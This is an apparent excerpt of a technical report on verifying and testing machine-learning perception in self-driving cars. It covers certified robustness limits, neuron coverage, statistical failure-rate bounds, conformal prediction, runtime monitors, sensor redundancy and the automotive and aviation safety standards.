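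A car on a country road at dusk has to handle confusing images that could be removed from a dataset. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) bases its method for assessing reliability on the premise that classes are separated. In the D, S ⊨ R scheme, this premise belongs to D, and a manufacturer would have to check it on images from the road.

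### Certified results against the ceiling

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now close to the estimated ceiling. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reaches 65.08% at 2/255, and one network from the 2026 verification competition does slightly better. A comparison with networks trained only to resist attacks suggests an explanation for this other than progress nearing its end.

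De Palma (2026) trained both kinds of network in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network provably classifies correctly throughout the region, and the share for which nobody has found a counterexample. The true share that the network classifies correctly throughout the region lies between the two.

| Network, each colour value changing by up to 2/255 | Proved | No counterexample found |
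|---|---|---|
| 2026 competition | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| Melis and colleagues, trained for certification | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| De Palma, trained for certification (average of six) | 64.43% | 70.62% |
| De Palma, trained only against attacks | 1.2% (first 500 images) | 73.26% |

The ceiling of 67.49% lies between the two figures in every row, so none of these results refutes it, but the last row makes it look doubtful. If the ceiling is correct, at least 5.8% of the test images must have counterexamples that a strong standard set of attacks failed to find. That is possible, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. Melis and colleagues couldn't determine whether a similar network has such counterexamples, because their verifier certified none of the first ten images when given up to 1,000 seconds for each.

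Testing the ceiling on the competition network would take less work. That network would exceed the ceiling if 22% of the cases its verifier left unfinished turned out to be provable. Larger changes give stronger evidence. Zhang and Sun found that the ceiling falls as the radius grows, so at 8/255 it should be well below 67.49%. Yet the best network in the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* answers 74% of cases correctly under attack at that radius. The best certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list there is 40.39%.

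So ambiguity probably does not limit certification on CIFAR-10 yet. More of the gap comes from the difficulty of finding proofs and from the accuracy that networks lose when engineers train them to be provable. Even by Zhang and Sun's figures, the Bayes error of their two image sets is only 3.1% to 5.2%. Most of the loss they predict comes from requiring the same answer throughout a region.

Engineers could relax that requirement so that a network only has to give the right answer on most of the region. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) finds that the Bayes error then limits the network as if the region were much smaller. In the interval example, if the network may be wrong on a tenth of the inputs within 0.1 of x, an input 0.08 from the boundary now passes, because only a tenth of its region lies on the other side. The ceiling rises from 90% to 92%. The gain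 can be much larger for images, since random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out. But the relaxed property no longer protects against someone who searches for the inputs that the network gets wrong.

### Proofs that still hold after the true label has changed

A proof can guarantee a wrong answer if its radius, the largest change it allows to each pixel, is too large. In 2019 a team published a network for handwritten digits with a proof that it classifies 87% of the test images correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues examined whether changes within that radius could alter the digit itself in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

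They wrote a program that looks for the closest image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and alters the original image towards it as far as the limit allows. One of them also altered 50 images by hand. They showed 40 people the altered images mixed with unaltered ones. Everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images, so the originals were hardly ambiguous. At least 70% of viewers saw a new digit in 37 of the program's 100 images and in 88% of the handmade ones.

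The network kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, roughly as the proof had guaranteed, but the changes to the images had often made that label wrong. The network's labels matched people's for 63% of the program's images and only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was mathematically correct, but its specification assumed that no change of up to 0.4 turns one digit into another.

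Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the program's images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network matched the new labels 51% of the time, but one network designed to resist attacks matched only 8%. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, although networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed two images of the same digit closer together than two images of different digits. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because anyone who had it could store one example of each digit and label each new image by its nearest example. People who trace the difficulty to perception similarly argue that defining a pedestrian is as hard as recognizing pedestrians perfectly.

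Tramèr and colleagues chose handwritten digits because no other vision task had networks that withstand such large changes. The radii for photographs are far smaller, but a road scene can have very little contrast. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat differs from the hedge behind by at most 5 of the 255 steps in every colour value. Repainting the pedestrian as hedge is then a change within a radius of 8/255. A network that is robust at that radius around the image has to give the same answer whether or not the pedestrian is there, so it either misses the pedestrian or brakes for a hedge. A radius of 2/255 avoids the conflict but protects against fewer changes. A thermal camera might remove the conflict, because the pedestrian is warmer than the hedge.

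### Putting "safe distance" into a formula

Vague legal terms are a separate problem, because they remain vague even if perception is perfect. German traffic law says that drivers must as a rule keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop if it brakes suddenly. This is already close to a formula. If both cars travel at speed v, the driver behind reacts after δ seconds, and the cars slow down at rates a_behind and a_front, where a_front is at least as large as a_behind, the gap must be at least

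vδ + v² / (2·a_behind) − v² / (2·a_front)

At 30 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and equally good brakes, the car behind needs a gap of 6 metres to avoid a collision. If the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the car behind at only 6, the gap grows to about 25 metres. The car-following benchmark from the yearly comparison of controller verifiers requires 52 metres at the same speed. A verifier can work with any of these numbers, but it can't determine which of them counts as "far enough" under the law.

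*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) replaces vague terms in a set of German motorway rules with precise ones. Vagueness therefore needn't prevent engineers from stating a rule formally, and they can publish their definitions for others to criticise. Whether those definitions match the meaning of the law is a question of validation, and a court may eventually disagree with the engineers' answer.

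Some terms are harder to express as a formula than distance is. The same German rule forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a "compelling reason", and nobody can list every compelling reason in advance. Henry Prakken (2017), in *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law*, examined Dutch traffic law for exceptions, conflicts between rules and open-ended terms, all of which have long made law hard to formalise. Applying "compelling reason" also depends on perception. A child running into the road is surely a compelling reason, so a formula for the term needs a definition of a child.

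A manufacturer can avoid choosing between readings of a single rule by always following the strictest one, since a car that keeps 52 metres away also meets a 25-metre minimum. But German law also forbids driving so slowly without good reason that the car holds up traffic, so extreme caution in following one rule can break the other.

### Specifications that allow "unknown"

The ceilings above arise partly because the network has to name a class. The people in the Tramèr study's formal set-up may declare an image impossible to label, but the network may not. A specification can demand caution instead of an answer. For the interval, it could say

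for all x and all x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ 0.1, f(x′) = true class of x, or f(x′) = unknown

A network can satisfy this for every input. It must output "unknown" between −0.1 and 0.1, because each number there is within 0.1 of inputs of both classes. It can output A or B everywhere else. The share of inputs for which a proof is possible rises from 90% to 100%.

Allowing the network to output "unknown" lowers availability, the share of inputs on which the system gives a usable answer. The network now outputs "unknown" on 10% of undisturbed inputs. A disturbance of up to 0.1 can also push any input between 0.1 and 0.2 from the boundary into the "unknown" zone, so a definite answer is guaranteed on only 80% of inputs. A specification therefore needs a second condition that limits how often the network may abstain, because otherwise a network that always outputs "unknown" would pass.

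Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related property, confidence-based robustness, which tolerates unstable answers near the boundary between classes. In one version, the answer has to stay the same under small changes only if the network was confident about the original input. This makes it possible to require robustness everywhere, because a network can change its answer partway between two photographs as long as its confidence is low around the change. The property is harder to prove because it covers every possible input instead of only regions around known images, and a network that satisfies it can still be confidently wrong.

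A network can express partial doubt by returning a set of labels, which engineers can choose with statistical methods such as conformal prediction. For a person pushing a bicycle, the set might be "pedestrian or cyclist". The car should brake for both, so the doubt doesn't affect the decision to brake. Vague categories are often harmless in this way, provided the rest of the software doesn't need a single label. The set "pedestrian or shadow" is more troublesome because the car should brake only for the pedestrian.

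Braking at every "unknown" would be unworkable. At 30 images a second, if 1% of results were "unknown", the brakes would trigger about once every three seconds. Waiting for several "unknown" results in a row would help with brief glitches, but not with fog, which affects every image for minutes.

A gentler response is to slow down until the car can stop within the distance it can judge reliably. If fog reduces the reliable range to 10 metres, the car in the braking example has to satisfy

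0.2v + v² / 12 ≤ 10

which allows about 9.8 metres per second, or 35 km/h. The requirement remains provable if the car really does recognise when an image is doubtful. That condition is as hard to specify as the original one, because "doubtful image" has no definition over pixels either. A network may answer "no pedestrian" with complete confidence when the pedestrian's coat matches the hedge.

Occlusion forces a car that must be sure of stopping to drive even more slowly. Suppose the car passes a row of parked vans and a pedestrian could step out from between them only 1 metre ahead. The car would have to pass the whole row at about 9 km/h to be sure of stopping in time. Few drivers go that slowly, and doing so would frustrate the drivers behind. At 30 km/h the car needs about 7.5 metres to stop. A manufacturer who allows that speed accepts that the car may hit someone who steps out closer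 than that, and no proof about the software can establish how often that happens.

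## How far testing and statistics can bound the residual risk

When nobody can prove how often a car will hit someone, engineers can try to measure it. Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after all design, proof, testing and monitoring. Putting an upper bound on it doesn't require defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels, because people can review each drive and see whether the car braked for whoever was in front of it. But engineers who rely on tests need a correct answer for each test image and a way to know when they have tested enough.

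### Test images without correct answers

Nobody can write a program that checks a pedestrian detector's answers, because that program would have to be a better detector. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a major bottleneck in validating driving systems. People can label the images instead, but a camera that records 30 images a second produces 108,000 in an hour. At ten seconds per image, one person would need 300 hours to label them.

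Metamorphic testing doesn't need labels. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks for that effect. In an example from *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025), doubling a program's numerical input should double its output. For a pedestrian detector, a mirrored photograph should give a mirrored result. If the network finds a pedestrian in the original but not in the mirror image, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. However, a network that misses the pedestrian in both photographs passes the test. *AutoMT* (2025) reports that existing approaches rely heavily on people to define these relations between inputs and outputs, and uses language models to extract them from traffic rules instead.

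*DeepXplore* (2017) compares several networks trained for the same task and searches for images on which they disagree. This needs no labels either, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the networks make.

### Neuron coverage

Testers of hand-written programs often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. A line that no test has run may hide a bug, so low coverage is a reason to continue. Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because almost every image passes through the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* therefore introduced neuron coverage, which counts units instead of lines:

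coverage = (units whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) / (all units)

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold t, which the tester chooses. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six units in which coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. Coverage also depends on the network. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7% of the units in one network and 83.6% in another, but nothing indicated that the first network needed more tests.

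Harel-Canada and colleagues checked whether higher coverage goes with better tests. They modified two standard methods for finding small image changes that fool a network, adding a term that rewards activating more units. They used the modified methods to generate 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks that recognised digits, classified photographs or steered a car. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the number of successful attacks in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

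The "defects" in this study were all successful attacks, so it doesn't show how coverage relates to the pedestrians a detector misses under ordinary conditions. But earlier evidence in favour of coverage had the same limitation. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that coverage-based tools had found faults mostly because they searched for adversarial images, which are abundant, and that the coverage they reached contributed little.

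Researchers have since proposed many refinements, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen. One of the best regarded, called NLC, measures how widely the outputs of units vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows why testers can't use it to decide when to stop. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a unit, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the tester has run more tests. NLC's designers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Running the +5 and −5 tests first gives 62.5, while running them last gives 100. In experiments, reordering the same tests reduced NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so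 a tester can't set a target such as 90% coverage.

Kim and colleagues also partly defend coverage. A test set made up only of rare, difficult cases may find many faults yet cover little of what a network does, so a weak correlation between coverage and faults doesn't by itself make coverage meaningless. Coverage could still show whether the tests are varied. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in language models, where coverage correctly reflected how varied the tests were in 26 of 33 configurations. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, which suggests that coverage responds to anything new, harmful or not.

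A likely reason, according to Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, is that units, unlike lines of code, have no clear meaning. A tester knows what they have tested after running the line of code that handles a wet road, but not after activating unit 4,017 of a network.

### Predictions without a causal theory

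*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a neural network will behave in future. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, regulators can expect it to protect them at 30 km/h, because mechanics explains how speed affects the force of a crash. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained network responds to. The paper's example is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In a small test set, the dangerous requests may all happen to contain the word "help". A toy that refuses any request with that word would pass, and might then explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without saying "help".

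This argument is persuasive about individual inputs but too strong about error rates. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote from a random sample, without a theory of why each person votes that way. If engineers draw 10,000 images at random from everything their cars meet, and the network gets 20 wrong, its error rate on everything the cars meet is very probably between 0.12% and 0.31%. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network works. The toy's test requests were a poor guide because somebody invented them. A random sample of children's real requests would probably have included dangerous ones without the word "help".

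But a random sample represents only the population it was drawn from, which doesn't include next winter's images or images from another city. An engineer would need the kind of theory that Stanovsky and colleagues find missing to extend the results to those images. Their proposed remedy, human approval for high-risk decisions, doesn't suit an emergency braking system, which has to act when the driver hasn't braked.

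### Thirty million hours without a failure

The size of the sample depends on how rare the failures must be. If a car fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it completes n independent hours without failing is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its hourly failure rate, because any higher rate would produce a failure-free record less than 5% of the time. To show that a car fails less than once in 10 million hours, its maker therefore needs 30 million failure-free hours. One car running day and night would take about 3,400 years, and a thousand cars would take about 3.4 years. A single failure raises the total to about 47 million hours. The thousand cars may provide less evidence than the formula assumes, because they run the same software, and cars that drive through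 the same fog don't provide independent hours.

Aircraft makers face even stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure must be one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. If engineers tested ten copies at once, they would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. Engineers can fix faults as they appear, but the later faults take too long to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

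Butler and Finelli were writing about software for aircraft and similar machines, written by people to a specification, so this obstacle is not specific to neural networks or vision. Littlewood came to a similar conclusion about ordinary software in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finding that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* presents a meaningful case in which the measurement is possible, but doubts that it is practical in every case. Conventional software also often has a specification, so a proof can cover inputs that no test has reached.

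### Miles driven by fleets

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for cars in 2016. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows how far driverless cars would have to travel to support claims about their rates with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
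|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20%, if similar to human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. A hundred cars driving continuously at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

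At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by themselves and had been in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. Human drivers would have had about one reported injury over that distance, so the comparison showed almost nothing. Later fleets have driven much further. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by the driverless taxi company Waymo, reported that its cars had substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 44 reported injuries in 56.7 million miles, enough to reveal a large difference, but only 0.6 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 54% chance of driving that far without a death.

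Even a very good crash record is weak evidence that a camera network meets its own requirement. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, so the camera network can miss a pedestrian without causing a crash. The record also covers only particular cities and software versions. If a new version replaces the network, a cautious manufacturer has to start counting miles again or find a reason to think the old ones still apply.

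### Confidence before the first mile

The 3/n rule assumes no prior knowledge of the car. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. The more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference answers this without asking engineers for more opinions than they can defend. In a simple version, they state only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some low value ε. Many different sets of detailed beliefs would fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. Here this means a rate of exactly ε if the engineers are right, and a rate just above the target p if they are wrong. After n failure-free hours, the probability that the rate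 is no higher than p is then at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The following amount of driving is needed to reach 95% confidence when the target is 1 in 10 million hours and ε is 1 in 100 million.

| Confidence θ before driving | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 90% | 8 million |
| 95% | none |

In the last row, the result comes entirely from the precautions. The contributor likewise concludes from the group's own research that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how confident engineers were beforehand.

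Engineers sometimes argue that a simple, carefully verified program may have no faults at all, which amounts to setting ε to zero. Bensalem and colleagues consider this implausible for a learned model of any real task, because its failures are too easy to find. The developer of a pedestrian detector therefore has to justify θ without appealing to the possibility that the detector is perfect.

### Weighting tests by use

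Some safety functions can be tested without millions of hours of driving. Suppose a driver needs the emergency brake once in 1,000 hours, and the brake may fail to act at most once in 10 million hours. It may then fail in at most 1 of every 10,000 emergencies, and 30,000 staged emergencies without a failure would be enough to show that it meets this limit. A simulator can run that many, and a test track might be able to. Staging emergencies doesn't shorten the test for needless braking, because any image could trigger it. At 108,000 images an hour, one false alarm in 10 million hours is about one in a trillion images.

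The shortcut works only if the staged emergencies resemble the real ones, in the right proportions. Engineers describe those proportions with an operational profile, which gives the probability of meeting each input in use. Bensalem and colleagues write the error rate that matters as

G = Σ Op(x) · [f(x) ≠ correct answer for x]

where Op(x) is the probability of input x and the bracket is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 at dusk and 1 in 100,000 by day, and that 5% of encounters happen at dusk. It then misses about 6 in 100,000 overall. If winter raises the share of encounters at dusk to 20%, the rate rises to about 21 in 100,000, although the network hasn't changed. Careful testing in both kinds of light wouldn't reveal this unless somebody also measured how often cars meet pedestrians at dusk.

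Zhao and colleagues, in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021), apply the formula to small regions of the input space. They estimate how often the network errs within each region, multiply by the probability that an input falls there, and add the results. Weighting by probability makes local robustness relevant to overall risk, since a fragile region matters little if no camera ever produces an image in it. The method requires a correct answer that holds throughout each region and an estimate of how likely each region is. This is manageable for a few measured quantities. For images, the estimate is difficult because nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, the same problem that made the ceiling on certified accuracy doubtful.

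### Conformal prediction and a shield for a taxiing aircraft

Conformal prediction replaces a network's single answer with a set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the correct one. For a 95% probability, engineers can take 99 labelled images that the network didn't train on and score its error on each, for example as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct answer. They sort the scores from low to high and use the 95th as a threshold. For a new image, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the set has a 95% chance of containing that answer.

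The reasoning holds for any network, however large or badly trained, although a bad one produces sets too big to be useful. It requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Images from a car driving into fog don't meet this condition. With this method, engineers still need at least 9,999 labelled images to produce sets that omit the truth at most once in 10,000 images, and almost 10 million to produce sets that omit it at most once in 10 million.

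The probability is also an average over all images. If a pedestrian appears in 1 frame out of 10,000, sets that contain only "no pedestrian" are correct 99.99% of the time, even though they miss every pedestrian. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating separately on images with pedestrians, but they then need enough of those images.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use such sets to restrict what a taxiing aircraft may do. They first calculate which actions are safe in each position, assuming the aircraft's exact position is always known. An action counts as safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe position within a given number of steps afterwards, with the best possible steering, is at most λ. During taxiing, the network outputs a set of possible positions, and the shield permits only the actions that are safe in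 all of them. If the set contains the centre and the left edge, the aircraft may have to steer right. If it contains both edges, there may be no action that is safe in both, and Scarbro and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could then stop or return control to a person. The method is like a perception contract that may fail with a known probability.

For an aircraft with perfect perception that starts safely and never gets stuck, they prove that the probability of becoming unsafe within n steps is at most

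1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ at 0.1%, that is 1.6% after 16 steps but 63% after 1,000, so a long journey needs a very small λ. For the camera-guided aircraft, they aim for a weaker guarantee that, with a chosen probability, each permitted action leaves some safe way to continue, assuming perception is perfect from then on. Even this would be straightforward only if the calibration images had the same distribution as those the aircraft sees under the shield, but the shield affects where the aircraft goes and therefore which images it sees. In their model of taxiing, the shield made the aircraft less likely to reach unsafe positions than a shield that relied on a single estimate.

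### Runtime monitors

No set of test images stays representative forever, so engineers can add a runtime monitor that triggers a fallback, such as slowing down. Many monitors, like the one for the Audi network, check for inputs unlike those recorded during development.

Unfamiliarity is hard to measure. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, to estimate how probable an image is. The models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs of animals and vehicles. A monitor based on those estimates would not have flagged the house numbers.

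An unfamiliar image is also not the same as a dangerous one. A new sculpture beside the road looks unlike anything in the training data, but the detector may handle it correctly. A pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge may produce an image much like thousands of images of hedges. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images would stop the car for the sculpture but not for the pedestrian.

The residual risk depends on the share of the network's errors that the monitor catches. If the network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of those misses in time, the car misses 1 in 10,000. But engineers can only measure that share on errors the network has made, and a good network makes few. If a monitor catches all of 20 recorded misses, the 95% lower bound on its catch rate is only 86%. The bound also holds only if those 20 resemble future misses, including ones caused by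 conditions nobody recorded.

### Two sensors and the failures they share

Redundancy offers a much larger reduction on paper. Take two channels, such as a camera with a neural network and a lidar with a hand-written obstacle detector, each of which misses an obstacle once in 10,000 hours. If either can trigger the brake and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of

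0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million. A manufacturer could check each channel with 30,000 failure-free hours instead of testing the pair for 300 million.

If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as heavy rain or a shared power supply, those shared failures alone occur at a rate of 0.01 × 0.0001 per hour, or once in a million hours. That is a hundred times the rate for independent channels. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from that 1%, so eliminating every failure that the channels don't share would barely reduce it.

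The calculation therefore depends on the shared fraction, which is the hardest part to measure. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for a hundred years and would probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions fail independently, and so fail together only once in 10 billion hours, which would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of a thousand.

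Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program received a million inputs each, and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The versions had the same specification, and presumably some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Two neural networks trained on the same labelled images have at least as much in common. A camera and a lidar are a better pair because they depend on different physics. A dark coat that blends into a hedge still reflects some laser light, so a lidar can distinguish it from the hedge by its distance. But the two sensors' failures aren't fully independent, because mud on the front of a car can cover both.

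If either of two channels can trigger the brake, the car brakes for the false alarms of both. Requiring them to agree removes most false alarms, but then a miss by either channel is enough to cause a collision. SMIRK has a rule against needless braking, so its makers could not simply let any one sensor trigger the brake.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Another way to reduce the amount of testing is to rely on statistics for only part of the car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They calculated that verifying a rate of one death per billion hours of driving would take around 30 billion miles, and pointed out that any change to the software could require repeating the test. Their alternative, responsibility-sensitive safety, sets formal rules for driving decisions.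 Engineers can then prove compliance with the rules and use statistical testing only for perception.

The rule for following another car is similar to the safe-distance formula for German traffic law, but it also allows for the car behind speeding up before it brakes. In the earlier example with braking rates of 6 and 8 metres per second squared, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared before braking raises the required gap from about 25 metres to about 27. If every driver obeyed the full set of rules, and the assumptions about braking and response times held, there would be no collisions. The rules can also be used to determine who is to blame when somebody breaks them. However, people can still be hurt in a collision that isn't the car's fault, and the car can apply the rules only to the people and vehicles it has detected.

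For perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose combining several sensing systems whose errors are approximately independent, so that engineers can test each one with a feasible amount of driving. Butler and Finelli's objection applies directly, because engineers still have to show how close to independent the errors are at rates too low to observe.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined the other premises in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). They accept the equations but show how much the braking rates depend on the road surface, slopes, bends and the condition of each vehicle. On a wet road, a car with worn tyres might brake at 4 metres per second squared instead of 6, while the car in front, with better tyres, still manages 8. The required gap then grows from 27 metres to about 65. A car that always assumed the worst combination would leave gaps that other drivers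 would constantly fill. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain into many smaller ones, each with its own values, so that the car keeps the long gap only where needed. The car then has to recognise which domain it is in, for instance by detecting ice before it brakes, and engineers have to measure how often it gets that wrong.

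## Whether compliance requires proof or a reasoned argument about risk

None of the main standards and laws for learned software in cars and aircraft requires formal proof for approval. Most of the automotive ones instead require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator has to decide whether to let people drive a car even if its manufacturer doesn't know, after years of testing, whether it fails to brake once in a million hours or once in ten million.

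| Document | Formal proof | How it expresses acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018), faults in vehicle electronics and software | Recommended, among other methods, at the two highest safety levels | No "unreasonable risk", with target failure rates for hardware only |
| ISO 21448 (2022), hazards that arise without a fault | Not required | No unreasonable risk, by criteria the manufacturer chooses and justifies |
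| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in vehicles | Not required | As in the two standards above |
| UL 4600 (2023 edition), autonomous products | Not required, but can serve as evidence | The manufacturer defines and justifies it |
| Draft UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Not required | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |
| EASA guidance on machine learning in aviation | One possible way to show that a model is stable | Existing safety targets for aircraft |
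| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, machine learning in aviation | Not required | Existing safety targets for aircraft |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Absent | An "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), robustness of neural networks | The subject of the standard | None |

### Rules for cars

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver could prevent it. At level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. Software has no such target, because it doesn't wear out and any mistake in it is there from the first drive. Developers instead choose from lists of review, analysis and testing methods, which become more demanding as the rating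 rises. Formal verification of individual software units is "recommended" at levels C and D, one grade below "highly recommended".

A network that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat has not malfunctioned in this sense, so ISO 21448 covers such cases instead. The manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more harm than human drivers do in the same conditions, and works out how much testing would show that the car meets it. Two companies can therefore comply with the standard while accepting different levels of risk.

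ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. It requires manufacturers to set safety requirements for their data as well as for the trained model, to keep checking the model after release, and to write an argument that the evidence is good enough. Of these standards, UL 4600 relies most on argument. It lists topics that a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety.

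On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the newest rules, which apply to cars that drive themselves without supervision, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version is for countries that approve cars before sale, and the other also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the version for countries with prior approval can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. That version fails if more than a fifth of them do.

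According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and the monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft sets no single performance figure that every car must reach.

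The result of a comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" depends on how the manufacturer models that driver. Suppose a competent driver takes one second to react and then brakes as hard as the car in the earlier example. From 15 metres per second, this driver needs 15 + 18.75 = 33.75 metres to stop, while the automatic brake needs 21.75. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the driver hits them, so an automatic brake that also hit them would be no worse than the benchmark. But a careful driver might have noticed the pedestrian waiting at the kerb and slowed down. In a proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK accepted that some manufacturers might use a reference driver and others a description of careful behaviour, provided they explain how they apply the concept.

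Officials were still drafting that guidance in 2026, and a UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit its own reference document only in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as a beginning in the federation's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but warns against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

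### Rules for aircraft and for AI in general

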